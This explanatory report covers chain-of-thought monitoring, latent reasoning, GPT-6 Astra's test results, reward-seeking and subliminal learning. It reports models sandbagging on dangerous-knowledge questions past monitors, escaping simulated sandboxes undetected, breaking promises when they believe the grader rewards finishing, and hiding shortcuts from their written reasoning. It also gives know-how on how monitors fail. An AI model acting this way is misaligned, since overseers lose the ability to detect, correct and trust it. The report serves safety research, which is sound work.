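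The monitors had to detect when a model relied on a hint, such as a user remarking "I think the answer is 1020". Ferreira and colleagues ran each question with and without the hint, and counted the model as relying on the hint only if it changed the model's answer to the hinted one. The monitors saw only the run with the hint. All the hints were correct, which made the task harder, because a model that gave the hinted answer might have found it by itself. If a model repeats a wrong hint, it almost certainly relied on it, so a monitor need only check whether the answer matches the hint.

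Some of the models ignored the hints or did worse with them, so the researchers first trained every version to exploit them. They compared monitors that read text with a probe that read the activations at the answer tokens. The probe learned from labelled examples which tokens and layers to weigh most heavily. It was the best monitor for most tasks and models, and it worked on both latent and written reasoning.

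Monitors that read text did well in mathematics because a model that copies a hint often contradicts itself. The written-reasoning model's answer disagreed with the last step of its calculation 79% of the time when it relied on the hint, and 4% of the time when it didn't. For latent reasoning, the logit lens turned the continuous thoughts into text that was noisy but often included numbers from the calculation. A monitor trained on this text did about as well as one trained on written reasoning. SIM-CoT's purpose-built decoder did not improve monitoring.

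In question answering, the monitor had less evidence to find, because many lines of reasoning can support the same everyday answer and a model can follow a hint while still giving a plausible justification. The written reasoning failed to mention the chosen answer in only 26% of cases where the model relied on the hint, compared with 7% of other cases. To test this explanation, Ferreira and colleagues swapped in reasoning from unrelated questions whenever the model had relied on the hint. The monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Turning the continuous thoughts into text helped even less, because SIM-CoT's decoder kept repeating a fragment that began with "People" and the logit lens produced mostly unreadable text. Earlier studies had found that models do just as well on such questions when researchers remove the continuous thoughts, so there may have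 been little reasoning in them to recover.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was latent, but their test on new data gives some reason for caution. When they applied the question-answering probes to an unfamiliar set of questions, the score fell to 0.76 for the model with written reasoning (a drop of 0.05), to 0.74 for CODI (a drop of 0.17), and to 0.53 for SIM-CoT (a drop of 0.25), which is barely better than guessing. The mathematics probes all held up well.

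Ferreira and colleagues also knew they were looking for reliance on hints, and had a set of labelled cases for training the probe. A person reading a chain of thought can notice a motive nobody had thought to test for, and then build a probe for it.

### Was the text ever the reasoning?

Some researchers doubt that losing the text would matter much, because they think models never really reasoned in it. Wenshuo Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that reasoning happens mainly in the activations and that the text is a partial report of it. A model's internal states can reveal whether its answer will be correct before it has written out the relevant reasoning. Researchers have also improved a model's reasoning by steering a few internal features, without having it write a chain of thought. On some tasks, meaningless filler tokens provide much of the benefit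 of real reasoning text, which suggests that the model needed the extra computation rather than the words.

The objection holds for many short tasks. If a model can reach its answer in one pass, the reasoning it writes may be a rationalisation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* itself warned that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety in such cases.

The case against relying on written reasoning is much weaker for long tasks. Even if all of a transformer's reasoning takes place in its activations, they can't carry a serial calculation beyond the last layer. To continue, the model has to put an intermediate result into a token. Filler tokens don't remove this limit, because they add room for parallel work but carry no results back to the first layer. Wang accepts that when a task requires explicit intermediate steps, text can be a real part of the reasoning and is easiest to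 monitor. Monitoring needs only enough information to catch some misbehaviour, not a complete account of the model's reasoning.

An incomplete record may also be better than the available substitutes. *What is neuralese?*, an essay opposing the move to latent reasoning, compares reading a chain of thought to interviewing a candidate for a high-stakes job. Interviews are imperfect, but no employer would drop them because brain scans might one day reveal candidates' intentions. The results on hints suggest that probes are more developed than the brain scans in this analogy, at least for known behaviours in small models.

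### How much can models do without writing?

The case for monitoring therefore depends on how many dangerous tasks are too long for a model to complete without writing. Researchers measure this with the no-CoT time horizon, the length of problem, in skilled-human solving time, that a model gets right half the time when it has to answer at once. They collect problems with known human times, forbid written reasoning and fit a curve to the results:

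P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, and β controls how quickly success falls as problems get longer. The horizon is h, since the formula gives one half when t = h.

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, applied this method to easy mathematics problems. He estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models, and found that horizons had been doubling about every nine months. At that pace, the best models would have reached about seven minutes by September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drew attention for solving complex problems without a chain of thought. *Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper by Gould, Ward and colleagues, also estimates no-CoT horizons for frontier models.

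Human solving time is an imperfect stand-in for serial depth. A problem may take a person several minutes because it involves a lot of arithmetic that a model can do in parallel, or because the person doesn't know a fact that the model remembers. A horizon measured in mathematics is also little help in estimating how long a model could plan a deception in its activations. The horizon's advantage over opaque depth is that it measures how much a model uses its capacity for serial reasoning, not just the capacity itself. However, developers can calculate depth before training a model, but can measure the horizon only afterwards.

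Horizons have doubled every nine months, while the depth of open models has barely grown. Leading companies don't publish the depth of their models, but Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model were more than twice as deep as the deepest open one. If they are right, most of the growth in unwritten reasoning up to the end of 2025 came from models making better use of the layers they had, which supports the capability explanation more than the design explanation.

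## Did its architecture make GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor?

The reported change in GPT-6 Astra's architecture may explain part of why the model was harder to monitor, but it can't explain all of it. Astra is the best real case for separating the effects of architecture from those of capability, because it combined a large gain in capability with a reported change of architecture, and OpenAI published detailed comparisons with earlier models.

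### The leak and OpenAI's reply

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, the technology news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, or looped layers. The report relied on an anonymous source (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). The technique is commercially valuable because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had recently helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning.

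Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, replied within hours that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", released in 2023. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI disputes The Information's account. The company accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but says it did not intend this.

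Pachocki's figure rules out the worst case, a model that can reason in its activations without limit. It is less informative about what changed between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it compares both with GPT-4. If Sol were half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra twice as deep, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. If Sol were one and a half times as deep as GPT-4, Astra could be at most a third deeper than Sol.

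The figure reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report very bad if true, but now wrote that the architecture was less bad than he had assumed. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but feared that it could lead gradually to models with many loops. Hashim reports that others objected to any step in this direction because they wanted a norm that developers never give up monitorability for performance.

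In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which came out on 3 September, the company reported a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability. Three days later, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called this kind of monitoring OpenAI's main bet for checking whether its alignment methods work, and wrote that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons:

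- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of these, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself unsupervised.
- Models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

The list does not include architecture. Pachocki also describes AI as "grown more than designed", produced by repeating a simple optimisation step with an enormous amount of computing power. If he is right, monitorability declined mainly because of the training process. That is still a departure from human design, but a different one from the architectural change that alarmed his critics.

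### What the tests found

OpenAI tests monitorability by having one model perform a task and a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what the first one did. Most of the tasks come from its paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. In some, researchers add a hint and ask the monitor whether it influenced the answer. In others, they ask which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score depends on both the share of real cases the monitor catches and the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor can't do well by flagging everything.

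A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. A monitor that also saw the model's actions generally did worse on Astra too. A monitor that saw only the actions did better on Astra, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hint.

Most of the drop in monitorability comes from Astra's chains of thought being shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, much of the gap closed. The gap remained in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions where a patient's opinion influenced the answer. In these, Astra wrote what looked like an independent reason for its answer.

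A model that can do more in each pass needs to write out less of its reasoning, whether the extra ability comes from more depth or from better training. But neither depth nor training obviously explains why a chain of thought of normal length would leave out what influenced the answer.

OpenAI and AISI also measured Astra's control over its chain of thought and its ability to do without one.

| Measure | Earlier models | Astra |
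|---|---|---|
| CoT controllability in OpenAI's test, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens | GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% | 60.9% |
| CoT controllability in AISI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol 48% | 93% |
| No-CoT time horizon, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| No-CoT time horizon, December 2026 | At most about 6 minutes | About 40 minutes |

Long chains of thought are harder to control, so a model that writes less can look more controllable than it is. OpenAI therefore compares controllability at a fixed length, so the 60.9% isn't directly comparable with its March scores, which were far lower.

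The December horizons come from 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's results. The two baselines differ because AISI's September figure is for Sol alone, while the December one is for the best model it had tested before Astra. Astra's own rise from 30.9 to 40 minutes is harder to explain. Both numbers are estimates of how long strong mathematics students would need, and AISI had limited time for the first, so the rise may be due more to a change in the measurement than to a change in the model. The difference is just over a third of a doubling, which is small compared with the gap between Astra and earlier models.

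A more serious concern is that contamination might have inflated the estimate, as AISI warned in September. The test uses competition problems, and if a model has seen some of them in training, it may recall an answer it could not have worked out in one pass. Even a few remembered answers to hard problems would raise the fitted horizon. But OpenAI's own tests also showed a gain. With written reasoning turned off, Astra could do far more tasks than earlier models, including some that require an immediate numerical answer. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

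OpenAI also instructed models to misbehave and avoid detection, to find out what they were capable of. In one test, the models had to answer questions about dangerous knowledge badly on purpose. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which also checks actions, caught almost none of these errors from either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming on purpose.

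Monitors did much better when the misbehaviour required visible actions or long reasoning. In a test of sabotage, a monitor that saw everything and was tuned to miss as little as possible caught almost all of it. In another test, Astra had to solve a mathematics problem in secret while writing software. These problems normally took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of output, and a monitor with full access detected the extra work every time. Astra still can't hide reasoning that it needs to write down, so the amount of reasoning it can do without writing matters a great deal.

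### The jump in unwritten reasoning

One way to look for an effect of architecture is to ask how much of the jump remains after allowing for the usual progress. If h is the measured horizon and ĥ is the one that the earlier trend predicts, the unexplained part, in doublings, is:

r = log₂(h / ĥ)

If Greenblatt's trend of doubling about every nine months had held, the best models would have reached roughly seven minutes by September 2026. AISI measured 30.9 minutes, so r is log₂(30.9/7), or about 2.1 doublings. Using the December figure of 40 minutes, r is about 2.5. At the old pace, that much progress would have taken one and a half to two years.

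The prediction is rough because Greenblatt used easier problems than AISI, and a trend fitted to a few models can be far off even when nothing unusual has happened. But AISI's own results show a similar jump. An increase from 6 minutes to 40 is 2.7 doublings, and Astra was the first model to come close to 40 minutes.

Whether extra depth could explain a residual of 2.1 to 2.5 doublings depends heavily on how deep Astra is relative to Sol, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Suppose the horizon grows in proportion to depth. If Astra were twice as deep as Sol, depth would explain one doubling and leave more than half of the residual unexplained. If Astra were four times as deep, depth would explain two doublings, or nearly all of the residual. Four times is the most that Pachocki's statement allows, if it covers Sol.

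Nobody has shown that the horizon grows in proportion to depth. Depth could matter less than that, since developers had already raised horizons for years with little extra depth, at least in open models. It could also matter more, because a model that can manage only 40 dependent steps in one pass can't solve a problem that takes 50, and a modest increase in depth could let it solve many such problems at once.

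A jump relative to trend could come from contamination, an unusually large improvement in pretraining, extra depth or some combination of these, so it is not evidence for any particular cause. It does count against the idea that Astra simply continued the earlier trend in capability.

### The jump in controllability

The rise in controllability from 16.1% to 60.9% may continue an earlier increase, although it looks just as abrupt. Percentages are misleading here because they can't go below 0 or above 100, so a fairer comparison uses the odds, the number of successes for each failure. The odds of following the instruction rose about elevenfold between GPT-5.5 Thinking and Sol, and about eightfold between Sol and Astra. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but controllability was already rising fast before Astra. If recurrence was new in Astra, as the press reports imply, it can't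 have caused the earlier rise.

A stronger argument comes from Astra's own training, where OpenAI found that the model's controllability increased over the course of reinforcement learning. A model's architecture and pretraining normally stay fixed during that stage, so something about the reinforcement learning must have driven the increase, although the architecture may have made the model more responsive to it.

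The direction of the change was also a surprise, because OpenAI had found in March that reinforcement learning makes models worse at controlling their chains of thought, although larger models do somewhat better. During one reinforcement learning run on OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, controllability fell by more than a factor of ten. Greater capability alone doesn't explain the reversal, because reinforcement learning made earlier models more capable too.

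OpenAI has not identified the cause. The simplest explanation would be a grader that penalises certain reasoning, since this teaches a model what not to write. OpenAI had found that it accidentally graded the chains of thought of several earlier models, though not GPT-5.5, and saw no clear loss of monitorability in them. It is fairly confident that Astra was under no significant direct pressure of this kind. Indirect pressure is harder to rule out. If training rewards a model for how it writes to users and other agents, those habits may carry over to its reasoning. This is close to the first of Pachocki's three reasons.

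Pretraining text about monitoring may also have made Astra harder to monitor. Researchers and journalists have written a great deal about companies reading their models' reasoning, and a model trained on this material might learn to expect a monitor. If so, it should write differently when a message merely mentions one. OpenAI's results on this are mixed. In a hacking test, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught every successful attack, but its catch rate dropped substantially when Astra was told about it. In the test of deliberate errors, telling Astra about the monitor made little difference. Even the first result doesn't show that the pretraining text was responsible, because a model might also react to such a message if it is better at inferring what the message implies.

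OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not cause the rise in controllability. The system card doesn't describe the comparison behind this judgement, and the judgement doesn't cover the gain in unwritten reasoning, where extra depth should matter most. The rise in controllability and the gain in unwritten reasoning may also be connected, since OpenAI found that controllability rose along with the ability to work without a chain of thought. A model that relies less on its chain of thought for calculation has more freedom over what it writes there. If recurrence did improve Astra's unwritten reasoning, it could have raised controllability indirectly.

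### OpenAI's November study

OpenAI's lifecycle study, published on 10 November and co-authored by Pachocki, used unwritten reasoning and controllability as proxies for monitorability. OpenAI linked unwritten reasoning to pretraining and architecture, and controllability to reinforcement learning and model-generated data. Astra fits this pattern, since architecture is a plausible cause of its longer horizon and reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of its greater control.

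The study judged pretraining by the base model's perplexity, which is lower for better predictions:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always split its probability evenly among eight tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity probably goes with better unwritten reasoning because a base model has to predict each token without first writing out any working. To give a high probability to the right number after "the total comes to", it has to do the sum in a single pass.

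draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathered more evidence for this link. The post reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and what the finished models can do without a chain of thought, and argues that architectural improvements such as looping can add to the effect. It calls on every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done.

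With such data, researchers could improve the residual test by predicting Astra's horizon from the base model's perplexity instead of from Astra's release date. The residual could still understate the role of architecture. If looping also makes a model better at predicting text, part of its effect will appear as lower perplexity, and the test will count that part as capability. In that case the two explanations would overlap, because the new architecture would be one of the ways OpenAI made the model more capable.

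OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but concludes that together they indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. The no-CoT horizon measures how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, not how much it leaves unwritten when it is free to write. Controllability measures only whether a model can follow instructions about its reasoning. OpenAI noted in March that a better test would measure whether models that pursue bad goals without being told to can keep those goals out of their written reasoning. Hiding goals in this way could be easier or harder than following odd formatting rules.

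AISI's tests of controllability have the same limitation because they rely on explicit instructions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but that this is still difficult to sustain over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use. In September, it had also found that Astra's reasoning was compressed and contained more unclear phrases than that of its predecessors, though people could generally follow it.

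Outside overseers lost some of their ability to monitor Astra because of how its reasoning was shown to them, not because of what it wrote. Users see summaries of its reasoning instead of the original text, and on long simulated cyberattacks up to 80% of the summaries AISI expected were missing. OpenAI could fix that without changing the model.

### Models from other developers

AISI's December findings suggest that monitorability is declining more broadly than it would if recurrence were the main cause. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

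In one of AISI's experiments, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can access, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The newest model, which AISI identifies only by the codename DERWENT, did so in 32%, and earlier models in less than 15%. Mythos refused to take part in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions.

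A change in OpenAI's architecture can't explain a result for a model from Anthropic. Anthropic publishes little about how its models are built and might have made a similar change. But the monitor in this experiment had no access to any reasoning, so shorter or less informative chains of thought can't have caused its failures. The simplest explanation is that newer models are more skilled at the task.

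## Does training on rewards and model-made data weaken human control?

Training on rewards and model-made data can both weaken human control, because a model can learn things from either that nobody specified. A reward specifies which results are good, but not how or why the model should produce them. Text written by another model can pass on habits that a careful reader would miss. How much control people lose depends on how far reward training moves a model away from human text, and on how closely the model is related to the one that wrote its data.

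### From imitation to reward

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate human text, so it picks up people's ways of reasoning along with their conclusions.

Reinforcement learning rewards results. If the grader checks only the final answer, a clear derivation and a garbled one earn the same reward as long as both get it right. Training makes whatever the model did to reach a correct answer more likely, even if no person would have done it.

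Developers often limit this drift by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then tries to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to each possible answer, and π_ref is the probability that the original model gives it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new model's answers, and it grows as the two models move apart. β sets how much the penalty counts. The best possible result is:

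π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β)

In this formula, r is the reward for an answer, and dividing by the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting Z · π* · exp(−r/β) for π_ref in the objective confirms the result, because the objective becomes β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest when π equals π*.

Suppose a behaviour appears in 0.1% of the original model's answers and earns one more point of reward than anything else. Its odds start at 1 to 999, and the reward multiplies them by e^(1/β). With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, so the behaviour ends up in about 96% of answers. With β = 1, the multiplier is about 2.7, so the behaviour rises to only about 0.3%.

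| How often the original model does it | Reward advantage | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.3% | 96% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.2% | 13% | 96% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 0.0003% | 2% | 99.8% |

The model still behaves mostly as it learned to from human text when the penalty is strong. If the penalty is weak, the reward determines its behaviour, and a small change in β can make a very rare response the normal one. However, the formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, and real runs stop earlier. A model also has to produce a behaviour before a grader can reward it, so training may never begin to reinforce one that appears once in a million answers.

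People choose both β and the reward, so none of this by itself implies a loss of control. But when β is low, their control depends almost entirely on what the reward measures.

### What DeepSeek's reward left out

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a well-known example of a model trained with rewards that did not measure readability. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained it from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, without first giving it examples of good reasoning. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between a pair of markers.

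The training raised the model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). The model also began to reconsider its own steps and try alternative approaches, although nobody had shown it how. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, attributes the switching to the base model, which had learned from several languages, mainly English and Chinese.

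This is roughly what we would expect from the formula. The original model gave some probability to reasoning in either language, and the reward did not favour using only one. Mixing languages may even have helped slightly, since performance fell when DeepSeek encouraged the model to use a single language.

For the next model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of examples of conversational, human-style reasoning, then used reinforcement learning that also encouraged consistent language. R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest. Because R1 also had more training of other kinds than R1-Zero, comparing their scores doesn't show how much making the reasoning readable reduced performance, but it evidently didn't prevent a high score.

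R1-Zero is a mild case because anyone reading its text could see the fault, and DeepSeek could correct it with better examples and a better reward. A model that behaves well for the wrong reason is harder to correct, because its behaviour looks fine.

### Siding with the grader

People have long known that rewards can encourage the wrong behaviour. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, from 2016, describes an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through behaviour the designers did not intend.

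Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking in that a reward-seeking model reasons about what its grader will reward and acts accordingly. Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that the boat was hacking without seeking, because it had no concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model might also notice that it could rig a set of software tests, but do the job honestly because it expects that a grader would probably catch it.

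That second model makes reward-seeking hard to measure, because it acts exactly like an honest one for as long as the grader rewards honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) got round this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their grader. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

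They had a language model write thousands of fake memos, news articles and training manuals about what OpenAI's automatic grader rewards and what somebody else prefers. They then trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version the grader favours list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in the Python language) and users favour ordinary loops. In the other version the preferences are swapped. The measure is the gap between the two copies:

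gap = log(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − log(R₂/(1 − R₂))

R₁ is how often the model uses list comprehensions when it believes the grader wants them and users don't, and R₂ is how often it uses them when it believes the reverse. If R₁ is higher than R₂, the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. Højmark and colleagues used trivial style choices because neither option is more correct, so a model has no other reason to prefer one.

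To check the method, they trained models to please a known authority and tested whether the gap identified that authority. It usually did, but the exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

They then applied the method to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run. The run targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader, whether the rival authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. The gaps between pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some tests but doubtful on others.

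The most worrying result comes from a test of honesty in which a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

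| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds that the early version would break its promise, and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern. The late version could be very honest, but mainly when it believed honesty would score well.

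Developers normally respond to bad behaviour by training against it, but a reward-seeking model may learn only that the grader penalises that behaviour in that setting, and may behave differently where it expects no grader. More varied training examples may not help, because a model that predicts its grader correctly gets full marks on all of them.

OpenAI did not release the versions tested here, and the safety training they lacked might have changed the result. Højmark and colleagues examined whether later versions had simply absorbed the fake documents better, and found that this did not account for the trend. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. So reward training doesn't always make a model a reward-seeker. Olmo 3's training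 may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, or something about OpenAI's run may have been unusual.

Capability may also be part of the explanation. Højmark and colleagues expect a model that better understands its own situation to discover reward-seeking sooner, even with the same amount of reinforcement learning.

Interpretability tools offer some help. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. When Anthropic steered Claude Fable 5 away from its internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was affecting how the model behaved.

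### Why seeking reward might spread

If reward-seeking starts out rare, there must be some reason it would win out over simpler habits that also score well. One proposal is that training on varied tasks favours it, because working out what the grader rewards is useful on every task, unlike tricks that work on only one kind.

Suppose a model uses a narrow trick in 1 answer in 100 and reasons about its grader in 1 in a million. Both strategies earn full marks, and each round of training doubles the weight of a strategy that earned them. After 20 rounds on a single task, both weights have grown about a millionfold, so the trick is still 10,000 times as common. If the 20 rounds are instead split evenly over ten tasks, each with its own trick, each trick gets two rounds and its weight only quadruples. Reasoning about the grader works on every task, so its weight doubles in all 20 rounds and ends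 up about 26 times that of any one trick. The example assumes that the habit carries over completely from task to task, which favors this result.

*Physics of RL*, a forum post, works out a toy model of this kind in which enough variety in training lets reward-seeking dominate by the end, however rare it is at the start. When training variety and the initial frequency of reward-seeking are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where it doesn't is close to a straight line.

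Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) proposes a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper tests the framework on several reinforcement learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

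If that prediction holds for frontier models, developers face a trade-off, because they add variety to make models more general. AI systems that build training environments could add much more variety. The Olmo 3 result fits the theory if Olmo's training was less varied than o3's, but it fits equally well with a theory in which variety doesn't matter. A training run that changed only the variety would be a much better test.

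### A penalty in the wrong place

People can also lose control of a model by applying a reward or penalty to the wrong part of its output. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident of this kind at Google, in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning during one training run. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

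The formula explains why this could happen. A penalty of size c on any text that mentions a shortcut multiplies the weight of openly discussed shortcuts by exp(−c/β), but doesn't change the weight of shortcuts taken without mention. Training can then reduce the penalty by removing the discussion and keeping the shortcut, and an overseer who read only the reasoning would see what looks like a great improvement.

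Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Because it was an accident, not a planned experiment, it doesn't show how strong a penalty has to be to cause harm. OpenAI saw no clear loss of monitorability after accidentally grading the reasoning of several earlier models, so the damage probably depends on what the grader looks for. OpenAI's lifecycle study found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can make it easier for a model to reshape its reasoning on request, which is different from hiding shortcuts.

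### Traits hidden in numbers

Model-made data raises a different problem, because the people in charge may not be able to see what they are teaching. The clearest example is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered and named in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up.

Researchers give a language model, the teacher, a standing instruction such as "You love owls". They then give it a few numbers, such as 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and ask it to continue the sequence with up to ten more of at most three digits each. It might answer 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. Software discards answers that contain anything but numbers in the requested format. The researchers then train a second copy of the same model, the student, on thousands of the remaining sequences, without the instruction about owls.

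Researchers then ask the student to name its favourite animal, phrasing the question in many different ways. The student often names the teacher's favourite. The preference also appears in other tasks, such as when a student mentions owls in a short story. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reply of a student whose teacher preferred cats: "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

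The same route can transmit more than a harmless fondness for owls. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites studies in which a measurable amount of misalignment passed from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a skill passed between models. Researchers trained a teacher to count the letters in words, had it answer ordinary instructions, and trained a student on the answers. The student became better at counting letters, while a control student, whose data came from a teacher without that training, stayed at the original model's score of 26.6%.

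### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the number sequences passed on the teacher's traits only when teacher and student came from the same base model. They also proved a theorem that helps explain this. According to the summary in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), a student that starts with its teacher's weights and learns from the teacher's outputs will, under suitable conditions, move in a direction aligned with the teacher.

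The core of the argument takes only a few lines. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher a small distance ε in a direction Δ of length 1, to θ₀ + εΔ. The student now takes a small training step δ. As *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, whether this brings it nearer to the teacher depends on how far the step points along Δ. The squared distance between the two changes by:

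‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ·Δ)

If δ·Δ is positive and the step is small enough, the distance shrinks.

It remains to explain why training on numbers should produce a step with a positive δ·Δ. Let J be the table of how much each output on the training examples responds to each weight. Because the teacher's weights differ from the student's by εΔ, its outputs differ by about εJΔ. Gradient descent on the squared difference, with learning rate η, gives the step δ = ηεJᵀJΔ. Therefore:

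δ·Δ = ηε‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a square times two positive numbers, so it can't be negative, whatever the examples are about. Training on numbers, recipes or computer code would push the student towards the teacher, unless the teacher's change had no effect on the teacher's outputs for those examples.

The argument requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights, because otherwise the same change in weights could have different effects in each model. It also covers only a small first step, and shows which way the student moves but not how far. Real students take many steps and learn from sampled tokens instead of the teacher's exact outputs. A student could therefore move towards its teacher too little for anyone to notice, so experiments are needed to find out whether it picks up a trait in practice.

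### What later experiments found

For a while it seemed that the effect might be a curiosity of one training method. Most of the experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction BA can use, and α sets its size. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the wording around the numbers. One student acquired a preference for wolves from data that included Qwen's default system prompt. At rank 32, it named wolves 50.4% of the time with that prompt and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile artefact.

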